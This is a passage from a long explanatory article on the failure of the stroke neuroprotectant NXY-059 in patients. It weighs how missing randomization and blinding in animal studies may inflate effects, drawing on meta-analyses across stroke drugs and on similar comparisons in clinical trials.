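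The investigators recognized that they needed confirmation and enlarged SAINT II from 1,700 to 3,200 patients to give it an 80% chance of reproducing the result. Lees and colleagues' analysis appeared online on October 26, 2006. Four days later, BioCentury's *NXY-059* (2006) reported that SAINT II had missed its primary outcome.

Shuaib, Lees and colleagues (2007) published the full results for 3,306 patients in *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke*. The drug group did very slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.94 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.06), but the difference was well within what chance would produce. No secondary outcome improved. The investigators now tested the apparent protection against hemorrhage after alteplase as a planned hypothesis, and it did not recur.

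Diener, Lees and colleagues (2008) then pooled the two trials in *NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke*. Among 4,894 patients, the odds ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.13, and 16.7% of patients on the drug died compared with 16.5% on placebo. The odds ratio of 1.20 in SAINT I, which had suggested a benefit, lies outside that interval. The drug had no measurable effect in patients, although it had cut infarcts by around 40% in animals.

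### The reanalysis by study quality

Macleod and colleagues searched three databases in July 2007, while researchers were still arguing about why the trial had failed. They had fixed their analyses before collecting any data. Of the eleven papers they included, nine measured infarct volume, in 29 experiments with 408 animals. The other two measured only behavior, by finding the weight of clot that would disable half of a group of rabbits. The normalized mean difference (NMD) uses a healthy animal's value as its zero point, and a healthy rabbit has no value on this measure, so they had to leave these two papers out of the NMD analysis.

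NXY-059 reduced infarct volume by 43.3% on average, with a confidence interval of 34.7% to 52.8%. Three of the nine papers reported randomization, five reported that the surgeon did not know each animal's group, and four reported blinded outcome assessment. Two reported all three. The nine papers reported concealment and blinded assessment more often than the papers in reviews of six other stroke treatments, and randomization about as often.

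The average reduction was 20.3% in experiments that reported randomization and 52.8% in the rest. It was 25.1% in experiments that reported concealment and 54.0% in those that did not (P < 0.001 for both differences).

Blinded outcome assessment made no significant difference, but Macleod and colleagues list it in their discussion with randomization and concealment among the measures their data suggest are important. Their data do not support this for blinded assessment. However, a comparison of four papers with five could easily miss a moderate effect, especially on infarct volume, which is less open to biased scoring than behavior.

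Two other differences in the same analysis do not appear to involve the experimenter's expectations. The benefit was 17.6% in rats with high blood pressure and 47.8% in healthy animals. Papers that named an anesthetic with no known protective effect reported an average benefit of 47.4%, compared with 4.3% in the two papers that did not name their anesthetic.

The two papers that did not name the anesthetic reported smaller effects than the other seven, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor quality inflated effects. It is much more likely that these papers differed from the others in some unrelated way than that failing to name the anesthetic nearly abolished the drug's benefit. The three papers that reported randomization may also have differed from the rest in some way unrelated to randomization.

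### How much nine papers can show

The table lists the nine papers by CAMARADES checklist score. The animal counts add up to more than 408, probably because some animals did not contribute usable infarct data.

| Animals | First dose after the stroke | Anesthetic named | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 mice | 30 minutes | No | 1 |
| 74 rats | 3 to 8 hours | Yes | 3 |
| 175 rats | 5 minutes to 4 hours | Yes | 4 |
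| 20 rats | 2 to 3 hours | Yes | 4 |
| 11 marmosets | 5 minutes | Yes | 5 |
| 44 marmosets | 4 hours | Yes | 5 |
| 72 rabbits | 5 minutes | No | 6 |
| 30 rats with high blood pressure | 5 minutes | Yes | 7 |
| 38 rats | 3 hours | Yes | 8 |

Macleod and colleagues also found that benefits were largest in papers with low scores (P < 0.001). But the nine papers have seven different scores, and five of those scores were each given to only one paper, so a trend across the scores is hard to distinguish from differences between individual laboratories.

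The P values for the separate safeguards have a similar problem, because the tests treat the 29 experiments as independent. Experiments in one paper share a laboratory, a species and usually a surgeon, and some share a control group. For randomization, the comparison is effectively between three papers and six. There are 84 ways to pick three papers out of nine, so even if the three randomized papers had found the three smallest effects, chance would produce that pattern one time in 84, or 1.2%. That is much weaker evidence than a P value below 0.001, and it is weaker still because randomization was one of eight checklist items that the reviewers could test.

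The result for high blood pressure apparently comes from one paper. Macleod and colleagues say that 7% of the animals were hypertensive, which matches the 30 out of 408 they list for Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2001), *NXY-059, a novel free radical trapping compound, reduces cortical infarction*. With nine papers, any given one has a one-in-nine chance of showing the smallest effect. The size of the effect in these rats also depends on the measurement used. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that infarcts in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, took up 22.6% of the opposite hemisphere in untreated rats, 17.4% at the lower dose and 14.5% at the higher one. These reductions of 23% and 36% are both larger than the pooled 17.6%, so the reviewers presumably used another measurement from the paper, such as total infarct volume.

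This paper probably also counts toward the randomization result. Its score of 7 includes points for peer review, the anesthetic and the hypertensive rats, so it must have met four of the remaining items, including at least one of randomization, concealment and blinded assessment. By the same reasoning, the rabbit paper reported at least two of these three safeguards, and the 38-rat paper reported all of them. These three top-scoring papers are probably the three that reported randomization, though the scores don't prove it.

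If so, the randomized average of 20.3% combines the hypertensive rats, the 38 healthy rats and the rabbits, which also made up most of the animals in the 4.3% group. If the published averages are treated as simple weighted means, the hypertensive rats account for about 15% of the total weight and the randomized experiments for about 29%. Without the hypertensive rats, the randomized experiments would average a reduction of about 23%, still less than half of the 52.8% in the non-randomized ones, so high blood pressure does not explain the gap by itself. The rabbits might explain much of what remains. Their strokes came from injected clots, a different kind of injury from the ones in the rat and marmoset papers, and the drug may have done little in that model.

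Macleod and colleagues acknowledge other factors could confound the association but consider a causal link the most plausible explanation. They also think it unlikely that incomplete reporting could produce differences this large, even though a survey of stroke authors suggested that some had used safeguards they did not report. Their explanation is believable because there are known ways in which a surgeon who knows an animal's treatment could change its infarct. The NXY-059 papers can't confirm it, because no two of them differ only in randomization.

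### Going back to the individual animals

Bath, Gray and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, asked the original researchers and AstraZeneca for data on each animal. They assembled 15 studies from 12 laboratories, with 585 animals, and had individual records for 442. Four of the studies were unpublished, and including them helps address publication bias. Macleod and colleagues knew of unpublished neutral or negative data on the drug, but had too few papers to test for this bias.

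In this larger set, 40% of the studies used randomization, 53% blinded the surgeon and 67% blinded the person assessing the outcome. These figures differ from Macleod and colleagues' mainly in blinded assessment, which they found in 44% of papers.

NXY-059 still reduced total infarct volume by 1.17 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.50) and improved movement by 1.66 standard deviations. It also reduced neglect, in which an animal ignores one side of its surroundings. Bath and colleagues found that the drug helped after temporary, permanent and clot-induced blockages when given up to three hours after the stroke.

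Bath and colleagues used the standardized mean difference (SMD), so their result cannot be compared directly with the 43.3%. If the standard deviation is 28.9% of the mean, as Ström and colleagues found in control groups of rats, 1.17 standard deviations would be a reduction of about 34%. That is somewhat lower than the 43.3% from published papers alone, but the conversion is too crude to show whether the unpublished studies caused the difference. The mix of species also differed, because Bath and colleagues' data included rats, mice and marmosets but no rabbits, which accounted for most of the 4.3% group.

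Bath and colleagues found evidence of performance, attrition and publication bias. They concluded that the drug did protect animals, although bias may have exaggerated how much, and that success in young, healthy males does little to predict how patients will do. One of the investigators, Richard Green, had coauthored both marmoset papers and the largest rat paper, and another, Alastair Buchan, had coauthored the paper on hypertensive rats. Their stake in the earlier work is a reason to read the analysis next to Macleod and colleagues' more skeptical one, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong, and including unpublished company data made it more complete.

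The two sides agreed on a remedy. In *Emulating multicentre clinical stroke trials*, Bath, Macleod and Green (2009) proposed that independent laboratories should test stroke drugs together, under a steering committee, with central data monitoring and a separate committee to judge outcomes. Randomization and blinding would be part of the study's organization instead of being left to each laboratory, and the laboratories would publish everything. Such a study would cost more and need more animals, since results vary more between laboratories than within one, but they argue that this is reasonable compared with the cost of a failed clinical trial. The SPAN trial, with its six American laboratories, has much the same form.

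### Other reasons the drug could have failed

If the gap between randomized and non-randomized experiments is entirely due to bias, the real effect of NXY-059 in these animals would be about 20%, less than half of the published average. The patients in SAINT II got no measurable benefit. Bias in the animal experiments could explain why researchers expected too much of the drug, but something else would have to explain why the remaining 20% effect did not appear in patients.

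Patients in SAINT II received the drug after an average of 228 minutes, later than most of the animals, for which the median delay was 145 minutes. Savitz (2007), in *A critical appraisal of the NXY-059 neuroprotection studies for acute stroke*, argues that researchers had never shown the drug to protect animals reliably at long delays in clinically relevant models and in several academic laboratories, so the clinical trials used an inappropriate treatment window. The two rabbit papers that Macleod and colleagues could not pool support this, since the drug improved behavior when rabbits received it early but not when they received it three or six hours after the blockage.

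Other evidence suggests that late treatment may not explain the drug's failure in patients. Some rats and marmosets benefited from treatment three or four hours after the stroke. Diener and colleagues found no difference in effect between patients treated before and after four hours. That comparison is weak evidence about very early treatment, because only about 2% of the patients in the two trials began the infusion within two hours of the stroke, and about 22% within three. Late treatment also doesn't explain the differences among the animal papers, because the hypertensive rats and the rabbits, which probably lowered the randomized average, received the drug after five minutes.

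Most of the patients also had other illnesses. In SAINT II, 77% had a history of high blood pressure. Macleod and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for the drug's failure in patients, because it helped hypertensive rats less. That finding rests on about 30 animals, though, and the treated rats still had smaller infarcts. If hypertensive patients had responded as these rats did, the trials might have shown a modest benefit. Savitz also criticizes the trials for including many different types of stroke, which could have hidden an effect limited to some patients. Diener and colleagues found no benefit in any of the subgroups they had chosen in advance.

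*Life after cerovive* (2007), titled after the drug's brand name, describes NXY-059 as a poor candidate on chemical grounds. It has low potency, and because it dissolves in water and not in fat, it hardly crosses the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's vessels. Macleod and colleagues also cite a criticism that researchers had never shown, by measuring markers in animals, that the drug scavenged free radicals.

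The concentrations in patients' blood looked adequate. Diener and colleagues report that 96% of the treated patients with measurements reached at least 150 micromoles per liter, which they describe as well above the protective level in animals. Results in hypertensive rats make this less certain. Zhao and colleagues found no significant benefit at the dose that produced about 80 micromoles per liter, but found one at the dose that produced about 391, which is higher than the 260 that the SAINT investigators were aiming for. The study had nine or ten rats at the lower dose, so it could have missed a real effect. The 391 and 260 figures may also not be strictly comparable, because the SAINT target counted only drug not bound to proteins in the blood.

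Antonic, Dottori, Macleod and colleagues (2018), in *NXY-059, a Failed Stroke Neuroprotectant, Offers No Protection*, tested the drug on human neurons grown from stem cells. NXY-059 did not reduce cell death at concentrations from 1 micromole to 1 millimole per liter, a range that includes the levels in patients. A mixture of three antioxidants, including vitamin C, protected the neurons strongly, which showed that they could be rescued. The researchers see the drug's failure to protect human neurons as an explanation for its clinical failure.

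A drug can protect rat brains and do nothing for human neurons, which would explain the trial's failure even if every animal experiment had been perfectly blinded. But the human neurons were tested in a dish, without blood vessels, and Lees and colleagues describe the radical damage that NXY-059 is meant to interrupt as occurring in vessel linings as well as in brain tissue. If the drug helped animals through their vessels, this experiment would have missed it. Running the same test on rat neurons would help show whether the species respond differently or the drug never acted on neurons at all.

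Chance is a less convincing explanation. The pooled trial results are compatible with an improvement of up to 13% in the odds of a better outcome, so the trials could have missed a small benefit. Nobody knows how a 20% smaller infarct in a rat would translate to the Rankin scale. The animal experiments mostly measured dead tissue after a day or a few days, while the trials measured disability after three months. Gao and colleagues think the failure rules out only this molecule at this dose and timing in these patients, not a role for free radicals in stroke.

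The 20% effect that remains in animals may not be real either. Only two of the nine papers reported all three safeguards, and a paper can report randomization even though the surgeon knew which group each animal was in. Publication bias would inflate both randomized and non-randomized results.

Macleod and colleagues conclude that unbiased effects are probably much smaller than stroke researchers used to expect, and that good experiments should be large enough to detect a 10% to 20% reduction in infarct volume. If infarcts vary as much as they did in Ström and colleagues' control groups, an experiment needs about 33 rats per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, and about 130 per group for a 10% reduction. The median sample size in the NXY-059 studies was eight.

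## Comparisons across many stroke drugs

The NXY-059 papers that reported randomization also differed from the rest in species, type of stroke and much else, and nine papers are too few to separate the effects of these differences from that of randomization. Making the same comparison for many drugs can help. If the rabbit studies of one drug happen to be the randomized ones, those of the next drug probably won't be, so such chance differences should partly cancel out, while a bias caused by omitting a safeguard should recur.

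Several reviews have compared studies across many stroke drugs. Studies that reported blinding the surgeon tended to find smaller effects. The average difference between studies that reported randomization and those that didn't is small and uncertain, and the direction of the difference varies by drug. Blinding the person who assesses the outcome seems to change the reported drug effect on behavior scores but not on infarct volume.

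### How to pool a gap across drugs

Pooling the experiments on every drug and comparing the randomized ones with the rest would not separate the effect of randomization from differences between the drugs. Suppose one drug reduces infarcts by 45% and another by 20%, whether or not the experiments are randomized. If researchers randomized eight of ten experiments on the stronger drug but only two of ten on the weaker one, the randomized experiments would average 40% and the others 25%. Randomization would seem to make drugs work better only because researchers used it more often for the stronger drug.

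Reviewers avoid this by working in two stages. First, for each drug, they split the studies by a study-quality item such as randomization, pool each group separately and subtract one average from the other. In the example, the difference would be zero for both treatments. Then they average the differences across drugs, leaving out any drug whose studies all fall in one group. Researchers call this approach meta-epidemiology because they use it to find patterns across studies, as epidemiologists do across people.

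In the second stage each drug's gap gets a weight of

w = 1 / (s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error of that drug's gap and τ is how much the true gap varies from drug to drug. Suppose one drug has a gap of 12 percentage points with a standard error of 3, and another has a gap of 2 with a standard error of 6. If the true gap were the same for all drugs (τ = 0), the first would count four times as much as the second and the average would be 10, with a standard error of 2.7. If the true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, the first counts only 1.6 times as much, the average falls to about 8, and the standard error nearly doubles to 5.3. This second version, a random-effects model, is more realistic for drugs as different as estrogen and cooling, but it makes a real gap harder to detect.

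### The average gaps

Crossley, Sena and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias in the Design of Experimental Stroke Studies*, applied this method to 13 meta-analyses with 15,635 animals. The treatments included cooling, tPA, tirilazad, melatonin and estrogens. They measured effects as the percentage reduction in infarct volume (the NMD). They counted a study as lacking a safeguard if the study did not report it, which probably blurs the comparison. In the table, a positive gap means the studies described in the first column reported larger benefits than the others.

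| Studies that | Meta-analyses | Animals | Gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not report blinding the surgeon | 7 | 8,921 | 13.3 | 0.2 to 26.4 |
| did not report randomization | 11 | 14,804 | 7.0 | −1.2 to 15.1 |
| did not report blinding the outcome assessor | 13 | 15,635 | 2.1 | −4.0 to 8.3 |
| used healthy animals, not old, hypertensive or diabetic ones | 10 | 13,639 | 11.5 | 1.9 to 21.2 |
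| scored 4 or less on the CAMARADES checklist | 12 | 14,886 | 3.4 | −1.7 to 8.5 |

Most of the treatments reduced infarcts by 30% to 40%, so a 13-point gap (13.1 in the paper's abstract) is a third or more of the typical benefit. But the interval for the gap nearly reaches zero, and six of the 13 meta-analyses contributed nothing to the estimate because none of their studies reported blinded surgery.

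Only the gap for blinding the surgeon is statistically significant, but randomization may matter too. The two gaps differ by about 6 points, and their intervals overlap so much that chance could easily produce the difference. The randomization comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 12 points or more. Crossley and colleagues warn that they may have dismissed a real source of bias.

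They suggest that randomization matters less for laboratory animals than for patients because the animals are similar in strain, sex, age and weight. Blinding the surgeon would matter more because the infarct depends on how carefully and for how long the surgeon blocks the artery. For blinded assessment, they point out that laboratories often measure infarcts with partly automated methods, which leave less room for observer bias. All three explanations are plausible, and the second fits other researchers' measurements of the duration of the blockage.

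The total checklist score was associated with almost no difference in effect, even though two of its items were each associated with one. Crossley and colleagues suspect that the other items dilute the ones that matter. They also cite O'Collins and colleagues, who likewise found no difference between high-quality and low-quality studies, but whose score left out randomization and blinding. A high total may still be associated with more consistent results, since Macleod and colleagues found in their review of nicotinamide that high-scoring studies gave more precise estimates of the overall effect.

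Crossley and colleagues repeated everything with the SMD and got broadly similar results, except that the gap for healthy animals was no longer significant.

Six years later, a group based mainly in Oxford set out to replicate this work and extend it to other diseases. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* (Hirst, Howick and colleagues, 2014) combined 31 systematic reviews, 20 of them on stroke, with 7,339 comparisons and an estimated 123,437 animals. Only 29% of the studies reported randomization, 15% allocation concealment and 35% blinded outcome assessment. Hirst and colleagues define allocation concealment in the narrow clinical sense, but most of their stroke data come from CAMARADES reviews, where the term usually means blinded surgery.

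Their results for stroke agree with those of Crossley and colleagues. Across all diseases, studies without randomization reported significantly larger effects, by 0.07 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.12), while the gap for concealment, 0.04, just missed significance. For stroke alone, the gap was significant for concealment, at 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12), but not for randomization, at 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08). The overall randomization result is due in large part to other fields, including bone cancer, glioma (a brain tumor) and emergency medicine, where some gaps exceeded half a standard deviation.

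Glioma and bone cancer studies also use rats and mice, and they showed some of the largest differences in reported effects between randomized and unrandomized studies. This is evidence against the idea that randomization hardly matters in animals because they are so alike. However, Hirst and colleagues found no significant difference between stroke and the other diseases (P = 0.08), so the contrast with stroke may be due to chance.

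A gap of 0.07 standard deviations is hard to convert into infarct volume, but two treatments allow a rough estimate. For cooling, Sena, Currie and colleagues reported a 10-point randomization gap, which Hirst and colleagues' table lists as 0.10. For NXY-059, the table lists a 32.5-point gap as 0.44. At those rates, 0.07 would be about 5 to 7 percentage points, roughly half of Crossley and colleagues' estimate for blinded surgery but well inside their interval.

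The two overviews' agreement on stroke is weaker support than it seems, because they share much of their data. Ten of Crossley and colleagues' 13 meta-analyses are also among Hirst and colleagues' 31 reviews, and CAMARADES researchers supplied unpublished figures for 19 of those 31. Hirst and colleagues also included two reviews of NXY-059, one by Macleod and colleagues and one by Bath and colleagues, that cover many of the same experiments. NXY-059 has one of the largest gaps for both randomization and concealment, so counting it twice raises the stroke averages.

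### Infarcts and behavior

If assessors' hopes affect what they see, blinding them should matter most for outcomes that depend most on judgment. Hirst and colleagues tested this after seeing their main results. Across all diseases, studies without blinded assessment reported effects on behavior scores that were larger by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.10). For infarct volume, the reported effects were smaller by 0.03, which was not significant. The two gaps differed significantly (P = 0.014).

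The stroke reviews show the same contrast. Ten compared behavior scores with and without blinded assessment, and unblinded studies reported the larger effect in nine. If blinding made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. Only erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, had a clearly significant gap by itself, of 0.33. For infarct volume, unblinded studies reported larger effects in seven reviews, smaller effects in ten, and equal effects in one.

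Behavior is where theory most strongly predicts a gap, but the gap found is small. It is an average over very different tests, some based on counts and others on an observer's impression, so the gap may be larger for the most subjective scores. Crossley and colleagues had tried the same analysis on behavior in stroke studies but had too few data for a useful answer.

In Hirst and colleagues' table, blinded studies of exercise, tPA and the memory drug piracetam reported significantly larger reductions in infarct volume than unblinded ones, contrary to Born's stronger claim that unblinded studies always report larger effects. Born also cites a meta-analysis of animal models of multiple sclerosis in which a lack of blinding increased the average effect on behavior scores by about 40%, and a lack of randomization doubled it. The multiple sclerosis review in Hirst and colleagues' table, which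 covers 64,769 animals, shows a gap of only 0.01 for each safeguard. The two analyses may not use the same data.

### Drugs that point in opposite directions

The average gap for randomization is close to zero in stroke partly because unrandomized studies reported larger benefits for some drugs and smaller benefits for others. The table gives Hirst and colleagues' figures for infarct volume, in standard deviations. A positive gap means studies without the safeguard reported the larger benefit, and a dash means there was no comparison.

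| Treatment | Comparisons | No randomization (95% interval) | No concealment | No blinded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXY-059, published papers | 9 | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.65) | 0.35 | – |
| Erythropoietin | 23 | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.48) | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| NXY-059, individual-animal data | 13 | 0.25 (0.01 to 0.49) | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Stem cells | 227 | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.20) | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Hypothermia (cooling) | 222 | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | 0.22 | 0.06 |
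| tPA | 231 | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Tirilazad | 43 | −0.21 (−0.39 to −0.03) | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Piracetam | 14 | −0.44 (−0.72 to −0.16) | – | −0.34 |
| Estrogen | 22 | −0.49 (−0.79 to −0.19) | – | – |

Non-randomized studies of NXY-059 reported much larger benefits than randomized ones, while studies of estrogen showed the reverse. Counting NXY-059 once, 18 stroke reviews compared infarct volumes in randomized and non-randomized studies. The non-randomized studies reported the larger effect in ten reviews and the smaller effect in eight, which is about the split expected by chance.

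The results for concealment are more consistent. Again counting NXY-059 once, studies without concealment reported larger reductions in infarct volume than studies with it in eight of 11 reviews, smaller reductions in two, and the same reduction in one. The clearest exception is melatonin, for which studies with concealment reported a benefit 0.31 larger.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. The hypothermia interval is about as wide as it would be if each of the 3,256 animals were an independent observation, so it has the same weakness as the P values in the NXY-059 review. Some of the significant gaps, in either direction, may therefore be chance differences between a few laboratories.

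*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the efficacy of tirilazad in experimental stroke* (Sena, Wheble and colleagues, 2007) pooled 18 studies with 544 animals. Tirilazad reduced infarct volume by 29.2% and improved behavior scores by 48.1% in these animals, but it did not help patients. The randomized studies reported larger reductions in infarct volume than the others, so a lack of randomization seems unlikely to explain the misleading animal results. Studies with concealed allocation reported smaller reductions than those without it, but the difference was small and its confidence interval included zero.

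### The unpredictability paradox

Some researchers interpret gaps in both directions as evidence that poor methods do distort results, but in a direction that nobody can predict. The term for this, "the unpredictability paradox," comes from the title of a 1998 review by Kunz and Oxman, which covered 18 comparisons and 1,211 clinical trials. Trials without concealed randomization overstated a treatment's effect on average, but the errors ranged from understating it by up to 90% to overstating it by 150% or more. For Kunz and Oxman, the paradox was that the best protection against unpredictable bias is to assign patients unpredictably. Later writers have used the term for the unpredictable direction of the bias.

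Hirst and colleagues tested this second idea by averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction. The randomization gap rose from 0.07 to 0.16, the concealment gap from 0.04 to 0.08 and the blinding gap from 0.01 to 0.08. All three were now highly significant.

Ignoring the direction produces a gap even where there is none. Suppose reviewers study twenty drugs, the true gap is zero for every one of them, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The average of the twenty estimates will usually fall within 0.04 of zero. If the reviewers drop the minus signs, the average rises to about 0.08, because values on a bell curve lie, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations from its center. A standard meta-analysis would give this average an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.12 and a P value below 0.001, although randomization made no difference to the results for any drug.

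For infarct volume in the stroke reviews, the randomization gap has a typical standard error of about 0.09, so chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.07 in reviews of that size. This is close to the 0.08 that Hirst and colleagues report for concealment and blinding. Part of the 0.08 may still be real, because larger reviews carry more weight and should show less chance variation. The 0.16 for randomization is harder to explain by chance, but even a real difference between randomized and non-randomized studies could come from dose, species or type of stroke rather than randomization, as may have happened with the rabbits in the NXY-059 papers.

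Hirst and colleagues acknowledge that some absolute difference is likely to arise by chance and call the method useful only as a guide. But they write in their abstract that randomization, concealment and blinding "reduced effect sizes" in the secondary analyses. Those analyses cannot show a reduction because they ignore the direction of the difference.

Howick, one of Hirst's coauthors, criticized the same reasoning later that year. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* (Howick and Mebius, 2014) discusses a 2011 review of clinical trials by Odgaard-Jensen and colleagues, which included seven comparisons of randomized and non-randomized trials. One comparison found significantly smaller effects in randomized trials. The other six found no significant difference, with three leaning toward smaller effects in randomized trials and three toward larger ones. Odgaard-Jensen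 and colleagues did not pool the comparisons, and concluded that non-random assignment distorts results in an unpredictable direction. Howick and Mebius pooled them and found no significant difference between randomized and non-randomized trials (P = 0.47).

Howick and Mebius mainly object that the reviewers' conclusion is unfalsifiable. The reviewers would have concluded that randomization matters if randomized trials had reported smaller effects on average, and when the trials did not, they concluded that it matters unpredictably. Howick and Mebius also worry that calling a bias unpredictable discourages people from finding out when it inflates an effect and when it hides one. They still regard randomization as good practice, partly because concealment and blinding are harder without it.

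A fairer test is whether the gaps vary more than they would by chance. Crossley and colleagues found that they did, for randomization and for both kinds of blinding. Hirst and colleagues attributed 89% of the variation in the randomization gaps to something other than chance, though this figure would be too high if the intervals were too narrow. The gaps therefore probably do differ from drug to drug, but this alone does not show that bias causes the differences.

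### One drug before and after the safeguards became common

Researchers can also check the effect of safeguards by following one drug as the methods used to study it improve. Interleukin-1 receptor antagonist blocks interleukin-1, a signaling protein that promotes inflammation. CAMARADES researchers published a critical review of the drug in 2009, and researchers who work on it told CAMARADES that the review had influenced their later work. McCann, Cramond and colleagues then compared 17 earlier papers with eight later ones in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Interleukin-1 Receptor Antagonist* (2016).

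| | Before 2009 | After 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reporting randomization | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| Papers reporting blinded surgery | 11.8% | 50.0% |
| Papers reporting blinded outcome assessment | 29.4% | 87.5% |
| Average reduction in infarct volume | 37.5% | 36.2% |

The percentages for randomization represent one paper out of 17 and seven out of eight. The average benefit hardly changed, although later tests of the drug were also harder in other ways. Researchers gave it under the skin or into a vein or the abdomen, while more than half of the earlier studies had delivered it directly into the brain, where it has the largest effect. They also tested it in aged and sick animals and after longer delays.

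This result counts against the idea that missing safeguards had produced most of the drug's apparent benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate bias. The confidence interval for the fall of 1.4 percentage points runs from a rise of about 7 points to a fall of about 10. If Crossley and colleagues' randomization gap of 7.0 points applied to this drug, the increase in randomization would have lowered the average by about 5.7 points. The increase in blinded surgery would have lowered it by about 5 points. Either fall alone fits within the interval, but together they would total nearly 11 points, slightly outside it.

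McCann and colleagues also looked at each safeguard across all 25 papers. Only blinded surgery made a significant difference. Studies that did not report it found reductions in infarct volume about 10 points larger. This agrees with the earlier overviews, but the evidence is weak, because the P value was 0.045 with seven items tested, and blinded surgery explained only about 3% of the variation between studies. When they checked the results with another statistical method, the only item they report as significant was a sample-size calculation, and the studies that had one reported larger effects.

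Unpublished results may matter more for this drug than any of the safeguards. McCann and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results were missing. After they adjusted for an estimated 30 missing experiments, the average reduction in infarct volume fell by 14 percentage points, to 21.9%. Such adjustments are rough, but this drop is larger than the difference associated with any safeguard.

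### Pooled analyses since 2020

Newer analyses have not settled the question, mainly because so few studies report blinded surgery. In the broadest, *A methodological review with meta-epidemiological analysis of preclinical systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Simon-Tillaux, Gerard and colleagues (2022) applied a two-stage method like Crossley and colleagues' to 763 studies from 63 meta-analyses covering many diseases. They found no association between the size of the effect and randomization, similar groups at the start, blinded outcome assessment, the handling of lost animals or selective reporting.

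Simon-Tillaux and colleagues could not test allocation concealment or blinding of the surgeon, because fewer than ten meta-analyses had usable data on either. Reviewers had rated the blinding of whoever induced the disease in 194 of the 763 studies, and judged it adequate in only 15. Simon-Tillaux and colleagues describe their results as consistent with Crossley and colleagues'. That is fair for the comparisons they could make, but these did not include the difference in drug effect between studies with and without blinded surgery, the result that most needed a second test.

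They also caution that their analysis may have missed real associations. In many meta-analyses every study had the same rating for a safeguard, so there was nothing to compare, and different review teams may have rated similar papers differently.

Drugs that release hydrogen sulfide, a gas the body makes in small amounts and uses as a signal, are another exception. Emre Aydıngöz, Teimoori and colleagues (2024) pooled stroke experiments with these drugs in *A meta-analysis of animal studies evaluating the effect of hydrogen sulfide*. The randomized experiments reported an average reduction in infarct area of 40.5%, compared with 25.2% for the rest (P = 0.01). Blinded assessment made no significant difference. Only one of the 34 papers reported blinded surgery.

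Emre Aydıngöz and colleagues call the randomization result unexpected. The compound used could explain it, since sodium hydrosulfide reduced infarcts by 27.9% and the other compounds by 40.0%. If researchers who used the other compounds randomized more often, randomized and non-randomized studies would differ even if randomization had no effect. The review does not test this.

*A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* compares animal experiments run jointly by several laboratories with similar experiments run by one. The joint studies were generally more rigorous, reported their methods more openly and used more animals. Any of these could explain a difference in results, so the comparison cannot show how much randomization or blinding contributes to that difference.

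## The same comparisons in clinical trials, and why the results vary

Reviewers have been making the same comparisons in clinical trials since the 1990s, with far more data than animal experiments provide, and their results are also mixed. Most reviews find that trials with poor randomization or concealment report slightly larger benefits on average, but they disagree about blinding. The reasons for this disagreement also apply to the animal comparisons.

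### Three decades of comparing trials

Researchers usually compare trials with and without a safeguard by dividing the odds ratio from the trials without it by the odds ratio from the trials with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. They code the results so that an odds ratio below 1 favors the treatment, which is the reverse of the convention in the SAINT trials. If unblinded trials of a drug give an odds ratio of 0.72 and blinded trials give 0.80, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.90. The odds ratio is 10% lower in the unblinded trials, which exaggerates the drug's benefit.

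In *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues examined 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses of treatments in pregnancy and childbirth. Trials with inadequate allocation concealment, in the narrow clinical sense, exaggerated odds ratios by 41% compared with properly concealed trials, and trials with unclear concealment did so by 30%. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated odds ratios by 17%. Hirst and colleagues cite the 17% as the effect of omitting blinded outcome assessment, but "double-blind" can cover patients, clinicians and assessors, so the effect can't be attributed to assessor blinding alone.

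In the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) tried to separate them. They used 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. They worked out who had been blinded in each trial, and wrote to the investigators of 54 trials to ask. The table gives their main results. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

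| Who was not blinded | Who reported the outcome | Meta-analyses | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The patients | 18 | 132 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 14 | 95 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Clinicians | Clinicians, through decisions such as readmission | 29 | 173 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Clinicians | Blinded patients or observers | 13 | 91 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
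| Assessors | The assessors, on subjective outcomes | 46 | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of the five comparisons found a clear average difference. Schulz's 17% corresponds to a ratio of 0.83, which lies just outside the intervals for assessors and for clinicians' decisions but inside the other three. For patients who report their own symptoms, the interval ranges from a large exaggeration to a large understatement, so the result is very uncertain.

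Moustgaard and colleagues also scored how much each outcome depended on judgment, from heart rate (low) to a depression rating scale (high). The ratios were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10 for low, moderate and high subjectivity. If anything, this trend is the opposite of what theory predicts, though the intervals overlap almost completely. In an unplanned analysis, trials without adequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by about 10%, much less than Schulz had found.

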